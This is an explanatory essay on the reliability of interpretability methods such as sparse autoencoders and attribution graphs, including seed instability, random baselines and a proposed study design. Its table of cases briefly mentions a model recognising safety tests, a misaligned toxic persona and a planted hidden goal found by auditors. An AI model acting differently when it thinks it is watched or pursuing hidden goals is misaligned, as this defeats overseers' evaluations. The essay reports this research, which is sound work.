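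To see how much this matters, the team made the same change in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The differences grew with each further layer, so a graph is more reliable for short chains of features than for long ones.

The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have no explanation and no inputs. In one case, the team gave Claude a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace the refusal back to its source. The dictionary represents such unusual text poorly, which seriously limits its use for finding unusual causes.

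A cross-layer transcoder can also simplify a mechanism too much. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer version collapsed the Copenhagen features into the first layer and no longer showed this exchange. If the exchange does occur in the original model, the cross-layer graph misrepresents the model's mechanism.

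### Causes that work through attention

Like the graphs, the team's follow-up experiments keep the model's attention patterns fixed at the values they had before any change. A feature that matters only because it redirects attention therefore has no arrow in the graph and no effect in the experiments.

Ameisen and colleagues give two examples in which this made the graph nearly useless. In the first, a text mentions "Aunt Sally", and when "Aunt" appears again later, Claude continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed, but not why the model attended to that word, presumably because "Aunt" came just before it.

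The second is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but leaves out the step where the model worked out that 1945 was right. The team investigated further and found three features that seem to be active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these features were important. The graphs for the couplet and addition have the same gap because they came before Anthropic's work on tracing attention.

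### Tests that are bound to succeed

The team tests its graphs with a procedure called constrained patching. They change a feature, compute the resulting MLP outputs once, hold those outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, and let the later layers run normally. They hold the outputs fixed because a cross-layer feature writes to many layers. If the change at layer 2 also altered what layer 3 computes, adding the feature's own contribution to layer 3 would count part of its effect twice.

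This solution has a side effect. Suppose the graph has an arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$, and $t$ reads from the last layer that the researchers hold fixed. With attention fixed as well, changing the activation of $s$ from $a$ to $a'$ must change the input to $t$ by

$$\Delta h_t = (a' - a)\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight the team used to draw the arrow. In an invented example, $a$ is 2 and the weight is 1.5, so the arrow has strength 3. Setting the feature to −2 changes the input to $t$ by $-4 \times 1.5 = -6$. The experiment could not have come out otherwise, so it confirms nothing about the model.

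Suppose a graph represents A as exciting B, B as exciting C, and C as making a word more likely. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing A automatically weakens B, so only the changes in C and in the word test the graph, because the original model computes those itself. The change of ending from "rabbit" to "habit" is such a test, since the model wrote the ending several tokens after the point where the team intervened.

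The same point applies to one of the team's own statistics. Across 20 prompts, the team ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph implied. The rank correlation was high, at 0.72, but part of that agreement was probably guaranteed because the team used constrained patching over three layers.

The team also typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. This is reasonable for finding where a feature acts, but it makes the effect look larger than it would at a layer chosen in advance. A fair control would test randomly chosen features at the same layers and report the largest effect for each.

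### Pushing too hard

Other experiments have also used very strong interventions like those in the study of unfamiliar names. For the acronym "DAG", Ameisen and colleagues found that reversing the feature for writing an A as the second letter hardly affected the result, but an effect appeared when they set the feature to five times its original strength in the negative direction.

The team again suspects that its features capture only part of the mechanism, which is plausible, and the graph had shown that this feature worked only indirectly. But the feature is never negative on real text, so making it strongly negative puts the model in an unnatural state, and a hard enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes.

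Two checks help distinguish these explanations. Researchers can steer random features equally strongly, as Hanna and Ameisen did in Qwen-3, and see whether the output changes in the same way. They can also report the effect at ordinary strengths, even if it is small. OpenAI's limit on incoherent answers in the persona experiments served a similar purpose, though a model can write fluently while in an internal state that no text would produce.

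### Different seeds give different features

An SAE starts training from random numbers set by a "seed". If the features belong to the language model, two SAEs that differ only in their seeds should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia-160M, a small open model. They trained two SAEs, each with about 33,000 features, on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

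They then paired each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other, choosing the pairs that were most alike overall. In an SAE, each feature has one direction that determines when it is active and another that it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a pair as shared if both directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which means an angle of about 45° or less. Only 42% of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with an SAE of 131,000 features, the figure was 30%.

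Training more SAEs with different seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these were hard to interpret, but some had excellent labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The feature paired with it in another SAE was active on fragments of longer words. A researcher who traced a model's error on legal text to the first feature might report a surprising cause that would not have appeared in a second training run.

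Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty agreed more than those that keep only the $K$ largest activations. Earlier studies of small SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% of features shared. Paulo and Belrose also learned from DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so agreement between those SAEs may come partly from their common starting point. The two researchers conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up a model's activity, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

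### Replies to the seed results

The main reply is that the features that vary from one SAE to another are mostly the ones that matter least. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

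The team then removed features from the reconstruction and measured how much worse it became. Because unstable features are active less often, they removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the stable features still harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much more.

Stable and unstable features also had different descriptions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable group and 32% of the stable group. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy. Researchers can therefore use the description as a rough warning sign, since a feature for a fragment of a word is more likely to disappear in the next run than one for a type of phrase.

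The unstable features together span much the same region of activation space from one seed to the next, so they are not pure noise. Each SAE seems to divide this region differently. A cause located there could be real even though the particular feature, and therefore its label, depends on the seed.

This makes the seed problem less serious but doesn't remove it. The average is higher than in the earlier study partly because of the model, the smaller dictionary and a more lenient matching rule, which compared only one direction per feature. And even if the effect is weak on average, an unstable feature could still strongly affect one unusual behaviour, which is the kind of case that interests people looking for surprises.

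Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a second reply in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Kenny Peng also led the position paper that defends SAEs as tools for discovery. They propose that models build their representations from a fixed set of basic features, and that an SAE finds the most common ones first. If so, larger SAEs should keep the features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. They found that about 70% of the features in a 4,000-feature SAE had matches in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,000 features. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for a standard method without sparsity.

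These results count against the idea that SAE features are arbitrary. However, the team tested two embedding models, which summarise whole texts, rather than the inner layers of a chatbot. The theory also predicts that a dictionary of limited size will leave out rare causes.

### Features that split or leave gaps

Even a reproducible feature may be narrower than its label. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Each feature for producing "during" covered only some of the contexts, and the features became more specialised as the dictionary grew. This is called feature splitting, and it can make a real cause look unimportant, since ablating one of a dozen related features may change very little.

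In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some cases it should cover because a more specific feature has taken them over. For example, a feature for US cities might be inactive on New York and Los Angeles. A researcher who labels it "US cities" and ablates it might conclude that the model's answer about New York doesn't depend on recognising a US city.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) describe a milder form that is easier to miss. A feature for tennis rackets weakens the feature for tennis without switching it off, and the more strongly the racket feature is active, the weaker the tennis feature becomes. They found that both forms systematically damaged the relations between general and specific features in SAEs trained on images. If language models show the same pattern, a ranking by activation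 would place the general cause too low when the evidence for it is strongest.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg predict that a general feature lost in this way should return in a large enough SAE, and they saw this happen in some cases. Grouping features by hand, as the Anthropic team did, also restores the general concept, but it gives researchers another choice they could make to fit the explanation they prefer.

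### Labels from untrained networks

A stricter test is to run the method on a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which words activated it. For the larger models, these judgments were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained models.

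The reason is probably that text has structure of its own. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word. When each token got fresh random numbers every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

Features in random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those in trained networks covered a wider range of tokens at later layers. A label such as "the word *during*" is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything, and a label that covers many differently worded passages is better evidence. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average label score doesn't show that SAEs have found something real in a trained model, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing real there.

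### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests the dictionary instead of the model. The researchers trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions in which they fixed either the decoder or the encoder at random values. The decoder holds the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction, and the encoder determines when each feature is active.

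| Measure | Fully trained | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature (chance is 0.50) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The last row is the most relevant to causes. Its test changes features so that a model places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French. A dictionary of random directions did this fairly well, so a successful intervention doesn't prove that the SAE found the model's own units. The test involves learning which of tens of thousands of features to change, and with so many to choose from, some combination is likely to work.

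In a third version, the decoder directions could move a little from their random starting points. This version reconstructed 0.79 of the variance, had labels nearly as accurate as the trained SAE's (0.88 against 0.90), and matched or beat it at editing. These are the most striking results, but "random" is a misleading word for this version. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, which leaves room for a learned component of

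$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

of its length. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, that is enough to learn a good deal. The fully fixed versions are the fairer comparison, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

In the same study, recovery rates on artificial data were sometimes much higher than 7 to 9%. The fourth design, which keeps the $K$ largest activations, recovered 43% of the known features when some were much rarer than others, and nearly all of them when all were equally common. When frequencies were unequal, every design recovered mainly the common features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presents its findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. It did not test transcoders, so its figures may not apply to attribution graphs.

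### Why a surprise needs more testing

A researcher who already suspects a cause may test one feature. A search for unknown causes tests thousands, and some will pass by accident.

Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 features, of which 20 really cause a behaviour. A test detects 80% of real causes and wrongly passes 1% of the rest. The search then finds 16 real causes and about 100 false ones, and the chance that any feature on the list is real is only

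$$\frac{20 \times 0.8}{20 \times 0.8 + 9{,}980 \times 0.01} \approx 0.14$$

Suppose another researcher has good reasons to think one particular feature has a 50% chance of being a cause. If it passes the same test, the probability rises to $0.4/(0.4 + 0.005)$, or about 99%. The difference comes entirely from how plausible each feature was beforehand.

Even without measurement noise, a feature can be a false positive because it disrupts the model in general or happens to matter only for the chosen prompts. Rerunning the test on those prompts won't help, since the same intervention on the same prompt usually gives the same result. If the researchers instead retest all 116 candidates on new prompts, and the errors are independent, about 13 real causes and one false one will remain, so about 93% of the list will be correct.

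Labels make the problem worse. Readable labels are easy to get, as the random networks show, and people looking through the 100 or so false positives will notice the ones that suggest a good story. They may then treat a feature active on legal citations as evidence that the model imitates lawyers, even though nobody would have predicted that feature before the search or accepted its absence as evidence against the idea.

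*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this with a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs. They found apparent brain activity when they did not correct for the thousands of locations they had tested. The paper argues that this correction would not be enough in AI, because a neural network may contain several structures that could each account for the same output. Ablating a real cause may have no effect if another structure takes over, and an explanation may pass a test that a rival explanation would also pass.

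### Safeguards

The simplest way to correct for running many tests is to use a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false positive among 10,000 features at about 1%, each test would need a false-positive rate of one in a million. A threshold that strict would also discard many real causes with modest effects.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies a less severe method, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. The method creates a decoy, called a knockoff, for each feature. The decoys have the same statistical relations to one another as the real features, but contain no extra information about the outcome. For feature $j$, let $W_j$ be the importance of the real feature minus that of its decoy. In a common version, researchers keep the features with $W_j$ at or above the lowest threshold $t$ for which

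$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

where $q$ is the share of false discoveries they will accept. Large negative values show how often a decoy wins by chance. If 100 features are above $t$ and 9 are below $-t$, the ratio is $10/100$, which meets a limit of 10%.

The method is only as reliable as its decoys. A convenient way to make them assumes that feature values follow a bell curve, which SAE features don't, because they are zero on most text. The method also tests only whether a feature is associated with an outcome, not whether it causes the outcome.

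Other safeguards limit what researchers can adjust after seeing the results. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, fixed their labels and groupings before measuring any effects. They could still choose labels that fitted the graph, and choose which graphs to write about. Keeping some prompts out of the search and writing down the expected effect on them would address the choice of labels. Publishing the number of features and prompts examined would help with the choice of graphs.

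Retraining the dictionary with a new seed is the most direct check on whether a feature belongs to the model, but it can take a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B takes about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, so five seeds would take about 19,000 hours. One for the 2-billion-parameter model takes about 210 hours. Gerasimov and colleagues were able to do 96 training runs for SAEs on a single layer of a small model. To build a better dictionary, they pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one, and its features were more likely to reappear under another seed.

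## How often the search finds something unanticipated

The studies behind the best-known cases don't support a sound estimate of how often feature search finds an unanticipated cause. An estimate would require knowing what researchers expected before each search and how many searches they ran, but these studies report no predictions written down beforehand, and most leave out unsuccessful searches. Several partial counts give some idea of how high the rate could be.

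### A ceiling of about one in four

A graph that gives no insight can hardly give a surprise. The quarter of prompts on which Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight, a share they find difficult to quantify precisely, is therefore a rough ceiling on the rate of surprises per prompt:

$$P(\text{surprise}) = P(\text{insight}) \times P(\text{surprise} \mid \text{insight}) \le 0.25$$

The team doesn't report what share of its insights were surprises. If one in five were, for example, the rate would be 5% of prompts. The team says only that many of its results were surprising and that, in its subjective view, the case studies revealed mechanisms it would not have guessed.

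The ceiling is loose. The team chose the prompts and decided what counted as satisfying, and a researcher might notice one odd feature in a graph that otherwise makes no sense. The figure is also per prompt, while most people would want one per behaviour. If a team tries five prompts for one behaviour and each has an independent 25% chance of giving insight, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.75^5$, or about 76%. Prompts for the same behaviour will often fail for the same reason, so the real figure is probably lower, but it could still be well above 25%.

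Lindsey and colleagues call their published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools". They present the cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, which requires only one good example of each. The sample may also leave out unexpected causes, because a cause that works by redirecting attention could not appear in it.

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) offers an outside opinion on hypotheses about text data. It reviews methods for generating them, including one based on SAEs, and calls the hypotheses "more intuitive than surprising". It values the methods because they make the search for hypotheses systematic. But a hypothesis can seem intuitive once someone has stated it, so this opinion can't replace guesses made before the search.

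### Behaviours chosen by an algorithm

Lindsey and colleagues picked the behaviours they studied by hand. Marks and colleagues came closest to automating that choice. They used an algorithm to find thousands of behaviours in Pythia-70M, then computed a circuit for each, made up of the features with the largest effects on the prediction and the links between them.

The researchers kept only tokens from general text that the model had predicted with a probability of at least 90% or 74%, depending on the experiment. They also left out tokens that the model could have copied. If "Chapter 3" had already appeared in a passage, they would not use a later "3" that followed "Chapter". They clustered the remaining examples by measures such as which features were active or how strongly each feature affected the prediction. They used 8,192 examples in most versions and 100,000 in one.

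The circuit for cluster 382 contains two mechanisms, although the cluster looks like a single behaviour, continuing a numbered list. For example, after "Chapter 1", "Chapter 2" and "Chapter 3", the model predicts "4" after the next "Chapter". Some features count upwards and work for many numbers and letters, which researchers call succession. Other features are much narrower. One detects that a 3 followed the current word earlier in the text and carries the 3 forward, which is a form of induction. The model combines the two mechanisms to get 4.

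In cluster 475, the model predicts the "to" that comes before a verb. One mechanism detects words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and another detects an object between the verb and "to", as in "They asked us to". Both affect the output, largely by separate routes.

Marks and colleagues write that each cluster seemed at first to represent a single mechanism. They formed this impression after the algorithm had produced the clusters and recorded no guess beforehand, so the finding is graded "no guess stated". It is also only mildly surprising, because earlier researchers had studied succession and induction thoroughly, using examples built for the purpose, and a grammarian would distinguish "excited to" from "asked us to" without looking inside a model. More encouragingly, the procedure recovered known mechanisms without anyone specifying them.

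These circuits still don't show how often the search finds something unanticipated. The paper labels the full circuits of these two clusters but doesn't explain how the team chose the clusters, and the online collection of all the circuits has no labels. The team measured how much of the model's performance each verb-agreement circuit preserved, but it reports no such figure for the clusters and leaves their evaluation as an open problem. The filter also removed all of the model's mistakes, which are probably where people would most want to find a cause they hadn't thought of.

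### A fixed sample of mistakes

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied only mistakes, collecting 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks covering instruction following, agent tasks, maths and coding. They used a failure only if they could identify the token where the answer went wrong and find a replacement that put it back on course. About 196 failures met these conditions, between 17 and 41% of those on each benchmark.

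For each of these failures, the team calculated how much each input token pushed the model towards the wrong token or away from it, and displayed the results as a heatmap. One prompt was a request for a travel itinerary without commas. The smallest model used a comma anyway, and the heatmap showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not pushed the model away from using one. If the heatmap did not suggest a cause, the team built a graph of how the model's internal states influenced one another across layers.

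On three of the benchmarks, the heatmap alone showed what had gone wrong in most of the usable cases. In maths, a substantial share of the failures remained unexplained even with the graph.

Tan and colleagues report how many failures they started with and which kinds they couldn't explain, details that most accounts of the better-known cases omit. But they used no SAE or transcoder features and didn't record guesses about the causes beforehand. Many engineers would also have tried the same explanations early on, since the most common was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant word. Even if a method explains most failures, that doesn't show that it often finds unanticipated causes.

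### The cases side by side

| Case | Stated expectation | Grade | New to whom | Strongest test passed | Independent replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in a profession classifier | Gender, built into the training data | Expected | Nobody | Ablation raised accuracy on balanced data | Yes, on larger models, with retraining |
| Planning a rhyme | Improvisation | Contrary to a stated guess | The team; others had reported planning | Suppressing "rabbit" changed the ending and the words before it | Partial: mostly rhyme sounds, not particular words |
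| Addition features reused in citations | None, though the team called the result unexpected | No guess stated | The team; the reuse may be new to the field | Swapping a feature changed the predicted year as expected | For addition itself, in earlier studies |
| Declining to answer about a stranger | Famous names would suppress the refusal | Expected, apart from some details | Nobody, apart from some details | Activating "known answer" features produced an invented answer | Yes, in an earlier study of other models |
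| Working backwards from a user's answer | A "clear guess" at the result | Expected | Nobody | Suppressing the features changed the calculation | Of the behaviour, in earlier studies |
| Toxic persona in misaligned models | Concepts from pre-training, none named | No guess stated | The team; others had proposed personas | Steering caused and reduced misalignment | Partial: similar features in other models |
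| Recognising safety tests | Visible in the model's remarks | Expected | Nobody | Suppression reduced such remarks and sometimes worsened behaviour | By the same company, on a later model |
| Planted goal in a blind audit | None recorded; organisers withheld the answer | No guess stated | The auditors | The answer matched the planted goal | On an open model, by people who knew the goal |
| Full stops in ChatGPT's texts | None | No guess stated | The team | A plain classifier relied on punctuation too | By the same team only |
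| Two mechanisms in clusters 382 and 475 | None recorded | No guess stated | The team; others knew of succession and induction | A large estimated effect on the output | For succession and induction, in earlier studies |

In one of the ten cases (10%), the search's finding contradicted the researchers' stated guess. In five others, the researchers stated no guess, and counting those as unanticipated too raises the total to six (60%). These cases are well documented because someone thought they were worth writing up, so neither figure estimates how often searches succeed.

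The rhyme case is the clearest example of researchers guessing wrong, but others have confirmed only part of the finding. The findings with the strongest independent support, such as the one about unfamiliar names, are mostly ones that researchers already expected.

### How selection inflates the rate

Suppose several teams search for the causes of 200 behaviours, and 50 of the searches give some insight. If 10 of those contradict what the team expected and 40 confirm it, the true rate of surprises is 10 in 200, or 5%.

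The teams then publish 8 of the 10 surprises, 8 of the 40 confirmations and none of the failures. Readers see 16 cases, half of them surprising. Leaving out the failures raises the apparent rate of surprises from 5% to 20%, and favoring surprises over confirmations raises it to 50%.

Readers can't undo this without knowing how strong the preference was. Let $k$ be how many times more likely a team is to publish a surprise than a confirmation. If half the published cases are surprises and a quarter of all searches give insight, the true rate is

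$$P(\text{surprise}) = 0.25 \times \frac{1}{1 + k}$$

In the example, $k$ is 4 and the rate is 5%. If teams had no preference, $k$ would be 1 and the rate 12.5%. If $k$ were 10, the rate would be about 2.3%. The published cases could look the same in all three situations.

Peng and colleagues give several examples of discoveries but don't say how many searches found nothing of interest. In one example, researchers used SAEs to compare two sizes of the language model OLMo2 and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Hardly anyone would have thought to check for that. The example supports the position paper's claim that such discoveries happen, but it doesn't show how many comparisons it takes to make one.

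Selection can also make unanticipated causes seem rarer than they are. A team that finds a strange cause and can't confirm it may leave it out of its paper, even if the cause is real.

### A study that would measure the rate

A study could avoid most of these problems by fixing the sample and collecting the guesses before anyone searches. It might take 200 behaviours from one open model, half drawn at random from automatically found clusters and half from benchmark failures. Every behaviour would stay in the count, including those for which the search found nothing.

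Several experts would then see the prompts and outputs, but no features. Each would write down up to five possible causes and seal the list. The guesses would have to be specific enough to suggest an experiment, since a guess like "the model uses context" would match almost any finding.

How many causes count as unanticipated depends heavily on the number of experts asked. If each has an independent 30% chance of naming a given cause, one expert will miss it 70% of the time, but a panel of five will miss it only $0.7^5$, or about 17%, of the time. The organisers would therefore have to choose the panel size in advance and report how many experts named each cause. They could also ask a language model for a long list of guesses, which would show whether a cause was hard to think of in general or only hard for five people with half an hour.

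Separate groups would next search for the causes, spending equal time on each behaviour. One would use learned features. Another would use simpler methods, such as editing the prompt, making heatmaps or comparing average activations. A third would unknowingly use a partly random dictionary like those in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Its results would show how often poor features still lead to a convincing explanation.

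Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, mixed ten texts with planted patterns, such as Croatian writing full of emojis, into 990 ordinary ones. SAE features revealed the patterns. A simpler search, in which a language model was asked to look for correlations, found them in some orderings of the texts and missed them in others. The organisers should run the simpler search more than once, because a single run could easily lead them to overestimate or underestimate it.

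Each group would have to predict the effect of its proposed cause on new prompts, and a separate team would run the experiments. Graders would then receive plain-language descriptions of the confirmed causes, without feature numbers or graphs that might reveal the method. They would compare each cause with the sealed guesses and mark it as named, partly named or not named. To check that the graders weren't marking everything as not named, the organisers could include some of the experts' own guesses, reworded as findings.

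Graders should rate a finding's importance separately from whether it was unanticipated. For example, an SAE learned the concept "a person named Katie or Kathryn" from congressional speeches. Experts probably wouldn't guess that such a feature mattered to a prediction, but discovering that it did might not be important.

People can also misread features in predictable ways. Marks and colleagues noticed that their raters often described a feature by its topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. Someone reading cluster 475 that way could miss both mechanisms, so at least two people should label each feature independently.

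Planting a few causes would test whether the searchers can find anything at all. These planted causes should not count towards the rate, because success depends strongly on how researchers plant a behaviour, as both *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) and *AuditBench* report.

The work would be manageable. Lindsey and colleagues say that when their method works, it usually gives them the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting all the follow-up tests. At two hours each, 200 behaviours would take one person about ten working weeks. Automation might shorten this. *ADAG* (2026) uses a language model to describe the parts of an attribution graph, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features automatically to reduce manual labelling. Someone would still have to check a random sample of the labels.

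The main result would be the number of confirmed causes that no expert had named, divided by the 200 behaviours. If there were 10, the rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 9%. The study should also report how many of those 10 the simpler search had found. Both figures would apply only to that model and that panel of experts. Lindsey and colleagues expect mechanisms to become harder to predict as models become more capable, so a rate measured on a small open model could be too low for a leading one.
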